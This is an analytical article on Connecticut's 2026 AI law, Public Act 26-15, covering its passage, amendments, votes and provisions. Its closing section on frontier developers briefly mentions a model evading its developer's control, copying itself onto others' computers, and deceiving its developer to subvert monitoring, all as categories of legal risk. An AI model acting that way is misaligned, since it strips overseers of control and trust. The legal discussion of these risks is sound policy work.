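# Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 on artificial intelligence: the 32–4 Senate vote and the law that followed

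## What did the Connecticut Senate pass, and what became of the bill?

The Connecticut Senate passed Senate Bill 5, a measure on artificial intelligence (AI) and online safety, on April 21, 2026 by 32 votes to 4. The House of Representatives passed the same text on May 1 by 131 to 17 (CT Mirror, 2026), and Governor Ned Lamont signed it on May 27 as Public Act 26-15 (the Act). Several of its rules took effect on October 1, along with other new state laws described in *New CT AI, data privacy laws go into effect Oct. 1* (Lockhart, 2026). Others take effect in stages until January 2028.

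The Act places duties on companies that train the largest AI models, operators of companion chatbots, employers, social media platforms, sellers of AI subscriptions and the state's own agencies. It also sets up training courses and studies. Many states would not allow one bill to cover so many subjects. Connecticut has no single-subject rule, according to *About Bills*, the Connecticut General Assembly's guide for the public, and a bill's title there may be "short but very general". This bill's title, "An Act Concerning Online Safety", fits that description.

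Supporters prefer to call the bill the C.A.R.T. Act, short for Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency. Connecticut House Democrats' *AI Caucus Applauds Senate and House Passage of C.A.R.T. Act* (2026) used the initials on the day of the House vote. IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026) mistakenly called the long version the bill's formal name. The phrase appears nowhere in the Act, and Connecticut statutes rarely have short titles.

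### From an outline to the Senate floor

Connecticut's legislature, the General Assembly, has 36 senators and 151 representatives. Members of both chambers sit together on joint committees, so a bill gets only one round of committee work. It may begin as a "proposed bill", a short statement in ordinary language of what a legislator wants. The committee responsible for the subject decides whether to have lawyers draft it as a statute, holds a public hearing, and votes. A vote in favor is a "joint favorable report", or a "joint favorable substitute" if the committee has changed the wording. The Legislative Commissioners' Office, the legislature's nonpartisan legal staff, then turns the result into a "file copy". The two chambers consider this version, which comes with a cost estimate and a plain-English analysis.

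Senate Bill 5 followed this route fairly closely. The official history, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute for S.B. No. 5* (2026), dates each step. The bill went to the General Law Committee, which handles consumer protection, on February 4. The committee voted on February 11 to have it drafted and had a text on February 25, so the bill had no statutory wording until about three weeks after February 4, the date usually given for its introduction. The public hearing was on March 4, and the committee reported a substitute on March 16. The file copy, No. 338, came out on April 2.

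Before voting on a bill, a chamber may send it to other committees that have a stake in it, and the Senate sent this one to two. The Judiciary Committee received it on April 8 and approved it on April 10. The Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills that cost the state money, received it on April 15 and approved it on April 17. Neither committee rewrote it.

### The amendment that replaced the bill

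The text the Senate passed on April 21 differed from the one these committees had approved. That afternoon, Senator James Maroney, a Democrat who co-chairs the General Law Committee and was the bill's main author, introduced a strike-all amendment on the floor, which deletes a bill's whole text and puts a new one in its place. It became Senate Amendment "A", with the drafting number LCO 4418 (for Legislative Commissioners' Office). The Connecticut General Assembly's *General Assembly Amendment LCO No. 4418* (2026) lists 24 senators, two-thirds of the chamber, among its sponsors.

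The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) lists many changes made by the amendment. The amendment removed a state technology advisory board, a research hub on AI and the workforce, a "safe harbor" program and a provision on AI and state employees' union contracts. It also replaced the committee's rules on synthetic digital content with narrower ones on data embedded in media files. Its additions included the limits on minors' social media feeds, the program for independent checks of AI models and the rules for state agencies' own use of AI. Much of the rest stayed, with new definitions, including the parts on companion chatbots and hiring software.

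CT Mirror reported that the amendment folded in several bills that had been moving separately through the legislature, including parts of two that Lamont backed. The March 4 testimony addresses a noticeably different version of the bill. The statement of purpose on the bill's official page is also outdated, since it still describes an Artificial Intelligence Policy Office with its own director, which the Act does not create.

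### The House and the governor

On May 1, with the session due to end within days, the House adopted the Senate's amendment unchanged and passed the bill "in concurrence". Any change would have sent the bill back to the Senate, and a disagreement between the chambers could have sent it to a conference committee, where it might have died. All 17 House votes against the bill came from Republicans, according to Keating (2026) in the *Hartford Courant*.

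Nearly two weeks then went by before the bill reached the governor, which is normal. Connecticut Public (2024), reporting on an earlier session, explained that the Legislative Commissioners' Office reviews every measure that passes to make sure the text is accurate and does what legislators intended, especially where they amended it. Senate Bill 5 received its public act number on May 11 and went to Lamont on May 14.

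Governor Lamont, who had threatened to veto the previous year's AI bill, signed this one on May 27. According to a flowchart from the Connecticut General Assembly, a governor has five days to sign or veto a bill while the legislature is in session and fifteen after it has adjourned. If the governor does neither in that time, the bill becomes law without a signature. The legislature can override a veto with the votes of two-thirds of the members of each chamber.

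### How long it is, and when it became law

News reports and law-firm summaries disagree on both points, and the official documents settle most of it.

Take the length first. PPC Land's *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models* (2026), an article in the marketing trade press, told readers that the Senate had passed 64 pages and 37 sections. Those figures belong to the committee's version. The article's own list of contents points the same way, since it includes state employment protections, which fit the union-contract provision that the floor amendment removed. CBIA's *Senate Passes Sweeping AI Mandates* (2026), from the state's main business association, put the revised bill at more than 70 pages, which is right. The amendment went through at least three drafts, and they grew:

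| Document | Pages |
|---|---|
| Committee version | 64 |
| Draft amendment LCO 4063 | 61 |
| Draft amendment LCO 4261 | 69 |
| Senate Amendment "A", LCO 4418 | 71 |
| Public Act 26-15 | 74 |

The drafts differ in substance as well as in length. The first, the Connecticut General Assembly's *General Assembly Amendment LCO No. 4063* (2026), defined a "consumer" for AI subscriptions as anyone physically present in the state, while the Act defines a consumer as a Connecticut resident. The second, the Connecticut General Assembly's *General Assembly Amendment LCO No. 4261* (2026), has the definition of AI used in the subscription rules in section 17, where it remains in the Act. The three-page difference in length between LCO No. 4261 and the Act is probably due to layout, since the House made no amendment of its own. None of these documents is 97 pages long, although that figure has circulated.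 The Act has 39 sections, not the 40 given in some news reports.

Sources disagree on when Lamont signed the bill. The Act itself, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), ends with the words "Approved May 27, 2026", and the bill history gives the same date. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act Concerning Online Safety (Public Act 26-15)* (2026), an entry in an online tracker of technology law, gives May 11, but that was the day the measure got its act number, which in Connecticut comes before the signature. Holland & Knight's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026), a law firm summary, gives May 29. The bill history lists no action on that day, which was fifteen days after the bill reached the governor. The firm may have mistaken his deadline for signing for the date he signed, but this is a guess.

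The June 2 event was a ceremony, held six days after the measure had become law. Connecticut Senate Democrats' *AI Bill Signing Ceremony* (2026), a press advisory, invited reporters to watch Lamont sign the measure that morning, and WSHU's *CT passes new AI law adding regulations on chatbots, social media* (2026) covered the event as the signing. The accompanying announcement, the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026), carries the June date but correctly says only that he "has signed" the bill.

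The difference has little practical effect because most sections start on fixed calendar dates. The five that take effect "from passage" deal with studies, advisers, state planning and a health competition, so the difference did not change how long any private company had to comply.

### What the Act contains

Most parts of the Act define their own terms, but several share the definition of artificial intelligence in section 17. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The outputs may be content, decisions, predictions or recommendations, and the system's objective may be explicit or implicit. This definition is broad enough to include film recommenders and spam filters as well as chatbots, and the terms in each part narrow what that part covers.

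Some parts do not rely on the definition. The rules on hiring apply to technology that processes personal data and "uses computation" to produce an output that counts in the decision, so they could cover a fairly simple scoring program even if no one would call it AI. The rules on generated media cover only systems that make images, audio or video, so they exclude programs that write only text.

In outline, the main parts are these:

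- Frontier developers, meaning those who train or intend to train a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations, may not adopt rules or contracts that let them punish staff for reporting catastrophic risks, and the largest must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.
- The Department of Consumer Protection must run a pilot program, ending in June 2030, in which up to five approved outside organizations check AI models against standards for preventing harm.
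- Operators of AI companions, chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user, must respond to signs of suicide risk and make clear that the companion is not human, with stricter rules for users under 18.
- Employers that let software weigh substantially in decisions such as hiring, promotion or dismissal must give the person concerned written notice before they decide, and they cannot use the software as a defense against a discrimination complaint.
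- Employers that file the federal notice of a mass layoff or plant closing must tell the state Labor Department whether AI or another technological change had to do with it, while a new Connecticut AI Academy will offer online courses to workers, students and small businesses.
- Social media platforms need a parent's consent before they show anyone under 18 a feed selected with data about that user, and they must by default limit such feeds to an hour a day.
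- Sellers of AI subscriptions must disclose the key terms in writing, including any limits they may place on use, and get the customer's written acceptance before they charge.
- Companies whose publicly available image, audio or video generators have more than a million users a month must, where it is commercially and technically reasonable, attach provenance data, which let people check whether the company's AI made or altered a file.
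- State agencies may use AI to deliver public benefits, or in work that materially affects people's rights or safety, only under standards from two central state offices, and must publish an impact assessment before they deploy a system they have bought.

The legislature tied most of the Act's duties on private companies to the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA), the state's general consumer protection statute, which forbids unfair or deceptive conduct in business. A violation of one of these duties counts as an unfair or deceptive trade practice, so the state attorney general can use existing CUTPA powers to enforce it. The frontier developer section has its own civil penalty instead.

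The second is the private right of action, which lets an injured person sue under a statute without waiting for the state to act. CUTPA ordinarily gives this right to people who have lost money or property. The Act removes it for subscriptions, hiring software, generated media and the general rules on companions. Those parts provide that only the attorney general may enforce them and that nothing in them creates a private right of action. The section on companions for minors reserves enforcement to the attorney general but leaves out the rest of that wording. The section on minors' social media feeds leaves out all of it and deems a violation an unfair trade practice.

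## Why did earlier bills fail, and why did this one pass?

Connecticut regulated its own agencies' use of AI before it tried to regulate anyone else's. In 2023, Public Act 23-16 required the Department of Administrative Services to list the AI systems in use at state agencies every year and to check that none discriminated unlawfully. It also set up a working group to consider, among other tasks, what rules private companies might need. The version of Senate Bill 5 that the General Law Committee reported included a working group with generally similar membership, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's analysis of that version.

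Maroney then wrote two bills aimed at private companies, one in 2024 and one in 2025, both numbered Senate Bill 2. Both passed the Senate, but the House never voted on either.

### A duty to prevent discrimination

The two bills arose from concern about software that helps make decisions about people. For example, a program that learns to rank job applicants from a company's past hires may rank women lower if the company mostly hired men, even though nobody designed it to. The law already forbids employers from discriminating in hiring, but enforcement relies mostly on complaints after the fact, and a rejected applicant may never learn that a program ranked her.

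Maroney wanted duties that would apply earlier. His bills covered "high-risk" systems, roughly those that weigh heavily in decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing. They placed duties on both developers, the companies that make these systems, and deployers, the companies that use them. According to Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024), the main duty on developers in the 2024 bill was to take "reasonable care" from July 1, 2025 to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Colorado enacted a similar law in 2024, and some other states used it as a model.

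Reasonable care is a standard from negligence law. It does not list the steps a company must take, so a court may have to decide afterwards whether the company did enough. The rule can therefore still apply as the technology changes, but a company will find it hard to know in advance what it requires. This is harder still for a developer, because the harm depends partly on what its customers do with the product. I think these difficulties explain much of the resistance to the bills, apart from anyone's view of discrimination.

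The 2025 bill defined algorithmic discrimination more narrowly than the 2024 bill. The committee version of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covered any condition in which a decision tool "materially increases the risk" of unjustified treatment or impact that disfavors people on grounds such as age or color. The 2025 definition, quoted in CT Mirror (2025), covered a use of AI that "results in any unlawful differential treatment or impact" on a protected group. This change brought the definition much closer to existing discrimination law, because the 2024 wording could have covered a system that had not yet harmed anyone, or an effect that was unjustified but legal.

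A committee draft (Connecticut General Assembly, 2025) also excluded spam filters, office ordering systems and many customer-service chatbots from the high-risk category. It added a third category of company, the "integrator", for businesses that build someone else's high-risk system into their own product. By 2025 Maroney had been narrowing the proposal and refining its categories for some time, but he still had not persuaded the governor.

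### Two Senate votes and no House vote

The Senate passed the first Senate Bill 2 on April 24, 2024 by 24 votes to 12, with all the Democrats in favor and all the Republicans against. Two days earlier Maroney had offered Lamont a compromise, but it did not satisfy him. Lamont considered the bill premature and thought the subject belonged to the federal government or a group of states acting together.

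Republicans made a similar case on the floor. Senator Tony Hwang said the state had spent several years on its data privacy law, and that he could not vote for a bill whose effects he did not understand. Senator John Kissel feared the state would end up questioning every business with 50 or more employees about its software. Senator Gary Winfield, a Democrat who supported the bill, replied that society has biases and AI "picks up on it". His colleague Saud Anwar, a physician, said insurers were already using algorithms to deny medical claims within a second of filing. In the technology industry, Microsoft and IBM supported the bill, the Consumer Technology Association opposed it, and Google, according to Maroney, had moved from opposed to neutral.

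The bill then needed a vote in the House, and House Speaker Matt Ritter, also a Democrat, could decline to call one. In Connecticut a bill dies if the second chamber has not voted on it when the session ends, so a governor who can persuade the speaker not to call a vote can stop a bill without vetoing it. Connecticut Public explained that this would also spare Lamont from threatening a veto in public, which he generally disliked doing. A week before the Senate vote, Ritter had warned Maroney that he was unlikely to call the bill unless it dealt with the administration's concerns about its first seven sections. After the vote he sounded more open, and said the governor's office would have to state plainly that it would veto the bill. The House never took it up.

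Lamont supported some AI legislation. In February 2025 he sent the Connecticut General Assembly his own bill, *An Act Addressing Innovations in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The eight-page bill opened with changes to a statute on how the state manages its data.

Maroney's second attempt reached the Senate floor on May 14, 2025, and he spent much of that day rewriting it. At about 9:30 p.m. he reached a deal with Senate Republicans, according to Government Technology's *Connecticut State Senate Passes State AI Regulations Bill*. Debate began an hour later, and the Senate voted shortly before midnight. The changes removed two sections and the definition of algorithmic discrimination, and exempted health care. People would still have had a right to know when a company used AI in a decision about them, but they could have appealed only if the decision was based on incorrect data. The bill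 also made it a crime to spread fake intimate images of real people.

Four Republican senators co-sponsored the revision, and the Senate passed the bill 32–4. All 25 Democrats and seven of the 11 Republicans voted for it. Hwang, Eric Berthel, Ryan Fazio and Rob Sampson voted no.

Maroney had given up the bill's central idea to get that result, and Winfield said so during the debate. Winfield voted yes, but he said that the bill had "a glaring hole in it" and that the compromise would damage people's lives. Maroney apologized to him on the floor.

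Lamont had said earlier that day that he worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations", in which Connecticut's would probably be stricter and broader than most. He also argued that the state's consumer protection laws were already strong. The next morning he seemed more open to the new version and promised to read it. Ritter was doubtful. He told reporters that Connecticut was too small to go first and that it would be easier to act once other states or Congress had. Vincent Candelora, the House Republican leader, said the Senate's margin might be large enough to override a veto.

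This was true, but it did not help, because the legislature cannot override a veto of a bill that the House has not passed. The 24 Senate votes in 2024 were already exactly the two-thirds needed for an override. In both years Maroney had enough senators but could not make the House vote. CT Mirror attributes the second failure to Lamont's veto threat, which the late changes had not removed.

### What was different in 2026

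In 2026 Maroney started earlier and had an ally in Attorney General William Tong. The two held a joint press conference in the first days of the session, and Tong quickly backed much of Senate Bill 5 and of its companion on data privacy, Senate Bill 4. His support mattered because his office would have to enforce whatever passed. Tong and Lamont had also both made the effects of chatbots and social media on children a priority.

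The new bill also replaced the general duty of care for high-risk systems with separate rules for particular uses of AI, such as companion chatbots and hiring software. CT Mirror said this approach mostly avoided new requirements for the state's businesses. That is fair as a comparison with the two earlier bills, but it does not fit the hiring rules, which apply to ordinary employers and which the business association CBIA opposed. The bill kept a much narrower provision on discrimination, under which using hiring software is no defense to a discrimination complaint.

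The third change was an agreement with Lamont. The governor had asked for two bills that session. Senate Bill 86 included a plan for a regulatory sandbox, a program in which companies may test products under relaxed rules. House Bill 5037 dealt with minors' use of social media. Maroney put parts of both into Senate Bill 5, so Lamont could no longer veto it without losing much of his own program. Maroney gave a more practical reason on the morning of the Senate vote. He said there were many AI bills on the calendar and little time left, "so we're trying to combine where we can".

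### How the text changed between February and April

The bill's first full text, the Connecticut General Assembly's committee bill from late February, was 97 pages long, a length also given in WSHU's *CT lawmakers consider AI regulation, online safety bills* (2026), which covered the March 4 hearing. The draft would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Policy Office in the Department of Economic and Community Development. The office would have run a "Learning Laboratory", in which approved companies would work with state agencies to study how the law should treat their products. Companies would have paid $5,000 to apply.

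MultiState's *Connecticut Scales Back AI Regulation in Third Legislative Push* described the office and a sandbox program as answers to Lamont's concern that Connecticut should attract AI companies. The file copy, released on April 2, contained neither the office nor the laboratory. It instead had a short instruction to the department to plan a sandbox, identical to the one in Senate Bill 86. The sandbox had been in the bill since the committee stage, although news coverage of the April debate presented it as part of the latest amendments. The main part of the governor's program added on the floor was the limits on social media.

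The final text is stricter on business than the committee's version in one respect, because the floor amendment deleted a "safe harbor" program. Under that program, a business that used AI could have joined an approved scheme, followed its guidelines and had an independent review every year. The state would then have treated it as complying with both the data privacy act and CUTPA, which would have been broad protection given CUTPA's role in enforcing the Act. The service workers' union SEIU 32BJ had asked the committee to close what it called safe harbor loopholes, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's report on the hearing.

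On most other points it is easier. The table compares three stages of the text.

| Point | File copy 338 | Draft LCO 4261 | Adopted LCO 4418 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Consumer" in the rules on AI subscriptions | Anyone physically present in the state | A Connecticut resident | A Connecticut resident |
| Core definition of an AI companion | A model that simulates human conversation | A system with human-like responses that can sustain a relationship | Same as LCO 4261 |
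| Listed exclusions from that definition | Mainly business and productivity tools | Five | Seven |
| Lawsuits by minors or parents over companions | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed expressly |
| A model that evades human control | A catastrophic risk in itself, if the harm is large enough | Removed as a separate ground | Removed as a separate ground |

The new definition of "consumer" changes who has rights. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's file copy, a tourist or a commuter from New York would have counted as a consumer while in the state. The Act excludes them but covers Connecticut residents even when they are traveling. Companies probably find the Act's rule easier to apply, since a billing address is a better guide to where customers live than to where they are at a given moment.

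The definition of a companion narrowed more. The file copy's wording could have covered most general chatbots. Connecticut General Assembly draft LCO 4261 added the test of a sustained relationship and excluded, for example, some video game characters, voice assistants and school tools. The Connecticut General Assembly's adopted amendment also excluded single-topic tools, unless their main function is to discuss mental health, and companies that supply a model to someone else and do not alone decide how users will encounter it. This second exclusion matters a good deal to the makers of the large models, whose systems run inside many other companies' products.

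The amendments also reduced penalties and limited lawsuits. The file copy allowed up to $15,000 a day for each violation of the general rules on companions, and LCO 4261 cut this to $1,000 per violation. The file copy and that draft both let a young user, or a parent, sue an operator for damages within three years. The Act has no such provision, so Maroney must have removed it between the second draft and the amendment that the Senate adopted. He also ruled out private suits over AI subscriptions, which the file copy had allowed by making a violation an unfair trade practice. Senator Paul Cicarella, the senior Republican on the General Law Committee, had praised the 2025 revision for limiting the litigation that developers and users might face, and the 2026 amendments made many similar concessions.

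The hiring rules lost several duties as well. In the file copy, an employer that relied on software for an adverse decision had to explain the main reasons and let the person correct data from elsewhere. LCO 4261 required only a notice before the decision, though with more detail about the data involved. The file copy also required courts and the state's human rights commission to consider an employer's testing for bias, while the later draft says that they "may" consider it.

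### The Senate debate

The Senate debated the bill for hours on April 21. Because the strike-all amendment had come in that afternoon, Cicarella spent most of the first hour asking Maroney to explain it section by section. Cicarella supported the bill and said he thought it would "do more good than any negative".

Several of his fellow Republicans objected to the process. Sampson said he had only just received the text, and that it was the third or fourth strike-all amendment in about 24 hours. The official history lists three. Senator Henri Martin had said before the debate that the bill tried to do too much and that the Senate might want to "really keep it simple". The objection to the process has some force because no committee had held a hearing on the long amendment in that form, although committees had considered many of its parts in other bills.

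Others objected to the substance. Stephen Harding, the Senate Republican leader, argued that a state of about four million people should leave regulation of a technology that was changing by the second to the federal government. Hwang thought the bill could hinder business. Two days later the Senate passed the data privacy bill by 31 votes to 4, and Hwang called the two bills "a double whammy on Connecticut businesses", CT Mirror reported.

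Supporters responded by citing harms that had already happened. Anwar described a teenage boy who died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him. Martin Looney, the Senate's Democratic leader, said history would not look kindly on those who wanted to wait. In Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Passage of Bill to Protect Residents from AI Harms* (2026), Maroney said the state could "no longer wait for DC to act".

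The vote was 32 to 4, the same as in 2025. CT Mirror did not name the four opponents, who may not be the same four as the year before. The official tally is Senate Roll Call Vote 128. Hwang and Sampson voted no in 2025 and spoke against the new bill, so they very probably voted no again. The speeches are a poor guide to the other two votes, because senators who criticize a bill in debate may still vote for it. In the 2025 debate, Harding criticized earlier versions of that year's bill and then voted for the revised one. If the party balance was still 25 to 11, at least seven Republicans voted for the 2026 bill.

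The two 32–4 votes had somewhat different support behind them. Four Republican senators had signed on to the 2025 revision. The 24 senators who sponsored the 2026 amendment were all Democrats, and four House Democrats joined them, including Roland Lemar, the House co-chair of the General Law Committee. This time Maroney had secured supporters in the House, where his earlier bills had failed.

### The House debate

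The House debate on May 1 was calmer and lasted about three hours. Senators had talked mostly about business, while representatives talked more about children and about whether the state could risk doing nothing.

Republicans gave two main reasons for supporting the bill. Several said it now dealt with their worries about small businesses. David Rutigliano, who had questioned the Democrats' Gary Turco at length on the details, told the House that the bill was not overbearing and would not stifle innovation. Others thought the danger to young people outweighed their usual dislike of regulation. Joe Hoxha said he did not want to wait for the federal government, regulators or the free market. Christie Carpino argued that a no vote would not protect anyone or help businesses.

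Some Republicans were unconvinced. Tina Courpas wanted Connecticut to compete with other states for companies. Bill Buckbee doubted that a state could do much to regulate the internet, and said the rules for minors felt "more like theater".

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Vote for SB-5 Roll Call Number 176* (2026) lists Courpas and Buckbee among the 17 Republicans who voted no. The chamber's other 32 Republicans voted yes, nearly the same share as in the Senate the year before. They included Candelora, who had pointed out in 2025 that Republicans as different as the conservative Sampson and the moderate Hwang saw problems with that year's bill. He had also said his party did not want to harm a developing industry.

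It is hard to tell which of the two reasons mattered more to Republicans. The bill had become easier on business since March, and it had gained rules on minors' social media, which gave members something popular to vote for. The bill would have passed the House without Republican votes, since it needed 75 votes and 99 Democrats voted yes.

### Would state rules drive innovation away?

In 2025, Lamont said that if Connecticut became known as a leader in regulating AI, some 30 other states would try to take its best programmers. He wanted AI to be a large part of the state's economy and preferred to "slow down a little bit". This was the fullest version of an argument made in all three years. Hwang made it more briefly, saying the state needed to be the best rather than the first.

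Maroney replied that he wanted to protect residents and teach them to use AI, and had never aimed to be first. He noted that New York had recently invested $100 million in AI. After the House vote in 2026, he said the state could "both protect residents and promote innovation", according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney, Duff, Delany Statement on House Passing AI Bill* (2026). The training courses and the sandbox plan were meant to show this.

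The argument about losing programmers seems weak to me for companies that make AI. Most of the Act's duties, including those on frontier developers, depend on where a company does business or where its customers are. A chatbot company that moved from Hartford to Boston would still owe the same duties to its Connecticut users. It could escape them only by giving up those users, and the same is true of a company in California. So the law gives AI companies little reason to leave, though the state's reputation might still put some off.

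The argument is stronger for employers. A business that hires in Connecticut can avoid the rules on hiring software only by giving up the software or hiring elsewhere, and a small firm has fewer people to read the law and write the notices. This burden may make companies slower to adopt AI.

Lamont's worry about a patchwork of state rules is separate and harder to answer. A company that sells in every state has to follow each state's rules, wherever it is based, and the National Conference of State Legislatures counted at least 550 AI bills filed in 45 states and Puerto Rico in 2025. Looney replied that he would accept national rules but saw little chance of getting them from Congress or the White House. That reply is about politics and doesn't address the burden on companies. In the reported debates, neither side offered figures on how a law like this affects investment.

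### Did the governor's deal decide it?

According to CT Mirror, the agreement between Lamont and Maroney cleared the way. After it, the House, which had declined to vote on AI rules the year before, was willing to bring a comprehensive bill to the floor. The comparison with 2025 supports this. The bill's author, the Senate vote and the governor were the same in both years, so support in the Senate cannot explain why one bill died and the other became law. In 2024, Ritter had held the bill back, citing the administration's concerns, and in 2025 he had said he tended to agree with Lamont.

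Some changes to the text also suggest that the administration influenced it. At the March hearing, Lamont's labor commissioner said her department lacked the resources for the planned research hub on AI and the workforce. The Department of Administrative Services warned that the limits on using AI under state union contracts could delay its modernization work. The floor amendment removed both provisions. However, the Act gives the Department of Consumer Protection the program of independent checks, even though that department also said it lacked money for new duties.

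Other things besides the deal had changed, some of them before the final amendment. Daniel O'Keefe, the economic development commissioner, had opposed Maroney's bills in both 2024 and 2025. In March 2026 he testified in favor of several parts of Senate Bill 5, including the AI Policy Office that the committee then removed. The General Law Committee approved the bill 21 to 0 that month. LegiScan's *CT SB00005* (2026) gives the later committee votes as 33 to 7 in Judiciary and 41 to 12 in Appropriations. All three votes took place before the Senate adopted the limits on social media, and they included House members because the committees are joint. They show that the bill had wide support by then, although the earlier bills had also passed committee and still failed.

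Ritter's own objection had also weakened. In 2025 he did not want Connecticut to be the first state to regulate in this way, but by May 2026 a growing number of states had passed rules on AI, so he might have been more willing to call a bill even without a deal. The deal is also hard to separate from the narrower approach, since Lamont may have agreed precisely because the broad duty on high-risk systems was gone. Narrowing was probably not enough by itself, because Lamont threatened to veto the 2025 bill even though it had lost its definition of algorithmic discrimination. But that bill kept wider rules than the 2026 one, so the comparison is imperfect.

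I think the governor's agreement was probably necessary for a House vote in 2026, but that it explains the size of the majority much less well. Democrats could have passed the bill alone once Ritter called a vote on it. The 32 House Republicans who joined them gave reasons related to small businesses and children, and none of those CT Mirror quoted mentioned the governor.

CT Mirror gave neither a date nor terms for the deal. On April 21, Lamont's spokesperson said the bill provided "helpful clarity" and promoted safety, but did not promise that Lamont would sign it. That promise came on May 1, the day of the House vote, though Ritter very likely knew Lamont would sign before he called the bill.

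## What must developers of the largest AI models do?

Section 2 of the Act, which covers the companies that train the largest AI models, is a whistleblower law that protects employees who warn of certain dangers. It does not require companies to publish a safety framework, report incidents to the state or hire an auditor, and it does not stop them from training or releasing a model.

Press accounts and some lawyers' headings therefore overstate this part when they present it as oversight of frontier models. The law firm Hunton put the section under "Frontier Model Governance", although the duties the firm described all concern whistleblowers. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) more accurately labels it "Frontier developer employee whistleblower protections".

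### Which companies it covers

The section applies to any "frontier developer", a person or company doing business in Connecticut that trains, or intends to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Foundation models, such as those behind the big chatbots, learn from a broad set of data and can adapt to many tasks. The threshold is based on the total number of operations, so a company can reach it by using many chips for a month or fewer chips for a year.

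A common rule of thumb gives the number of training operations as six times the model's parameters times its training tokens. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

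6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

This is 20% over the threshold. With 30 trillion tokens, the same model would take 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. But the total also includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages in which a developer trains the model further on chosen examples or rewards it for succeeding at tasks. If the company used another 1.5 × 10^25 operations on those stages, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26 and the section would apply. In some designs, only part of the network works on each token, so the formula should include only the active parameters.

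The law is less clear about companies that fine-tune a model someone else trained. The definition counts computing power that the company itself "uses, or intends to use", so a start-up that lightly adjusts a large open model probably does not have to count what the original maker used. However, the definition also includes "any computing power used for original training", without specifying whose.

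A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the last calendar year. Because affiliates count, a rich company cannot escape the extra duties by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary that earns little.

Connecticut keeps no register of these companies, but California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds, so their laws are a good guide to who qualifies. MultiState (2025) gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples of developers under California's law, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) listed OpenAI and Anthropic among those that must register in New York. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI probably qualify too. These are outsiders' judgments, and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) noted that no company's name appears in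 New York's law or in the state's announcement. New York must publish a list of the large developers that have registered, which should soon make this clearer.

The 10^26 threshold is useful because a company can work out before training whether its model will cross it. But it is only a rough measure of danger, since better training methods can make a smaller model just as capable. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged this problem and told a state department to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the definitions. Connecticut has no such procedure, so only a new act can change its threshold.

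### Which dangers count

The section is about warnings of "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model either gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

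The risk can come from developing, storing or using a model as well as from releasing it, so a model that never leaves the company can qualify. The harm must come from a single incident, which excludes a lot. If a model committed a thousand unrelated frauds of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but probably no one incident would be large enough. A "cyberattack" requires both unauthorized access and damage to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Breaking in and only copying files would not meet that definition, although the copying might be theft. Falls in share prices do not count as property damage.

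There are three exclusions:

- information that the model gives out, if people can already get it in much the same form from another source
- lawful activity of the federal government
- a combination of the model with other software, if the model did not materially increase the risk

Connecticut's exclusion for public information differs from California's by one word. California's version requires a source other than "a foundation model", while Connecticut's requires one other than "the foundation model". A company in Connecticut could therefore argue that its model's advice on weapons creates no catastrophic risk because a rival's public chatbot gives the same advice, an argument that California's wording rules out.

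The definition of catastrophic risk also depends on the term "frontier model", which the section never defines. Hunton noted that Connecticut put the computing threshold in its definition of a developer, while California defines the model separately. A court would probably read "frontier model" to mean a model above that threshold.

California, New York and Illinois all list a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a third way a catastrophe may come about. Connecticut's legislators removed that ground while amending the bill, and this is the largest difference from the other states' laws. In Connecticut, a model that evades its developer's control counts only if the expected harm also involves a weapon, a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes. Many serious escapes would involve one of these, since a model that copied itself onto other people's computers would probably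 have to break into them. But an employee who has seen only that the controls failed will find it harder to show that the definition applies.

### What a developer owes its staff

Most of the protections are for "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address certain dangers. These dangers include harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of or tampering with a model's weights (its learned parameters) that causes injury or property loss, and loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's control or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Safety researchers and many security engineers would qualify, but salespeople would not, and engineers who build models without responsibility for these dangers might not.

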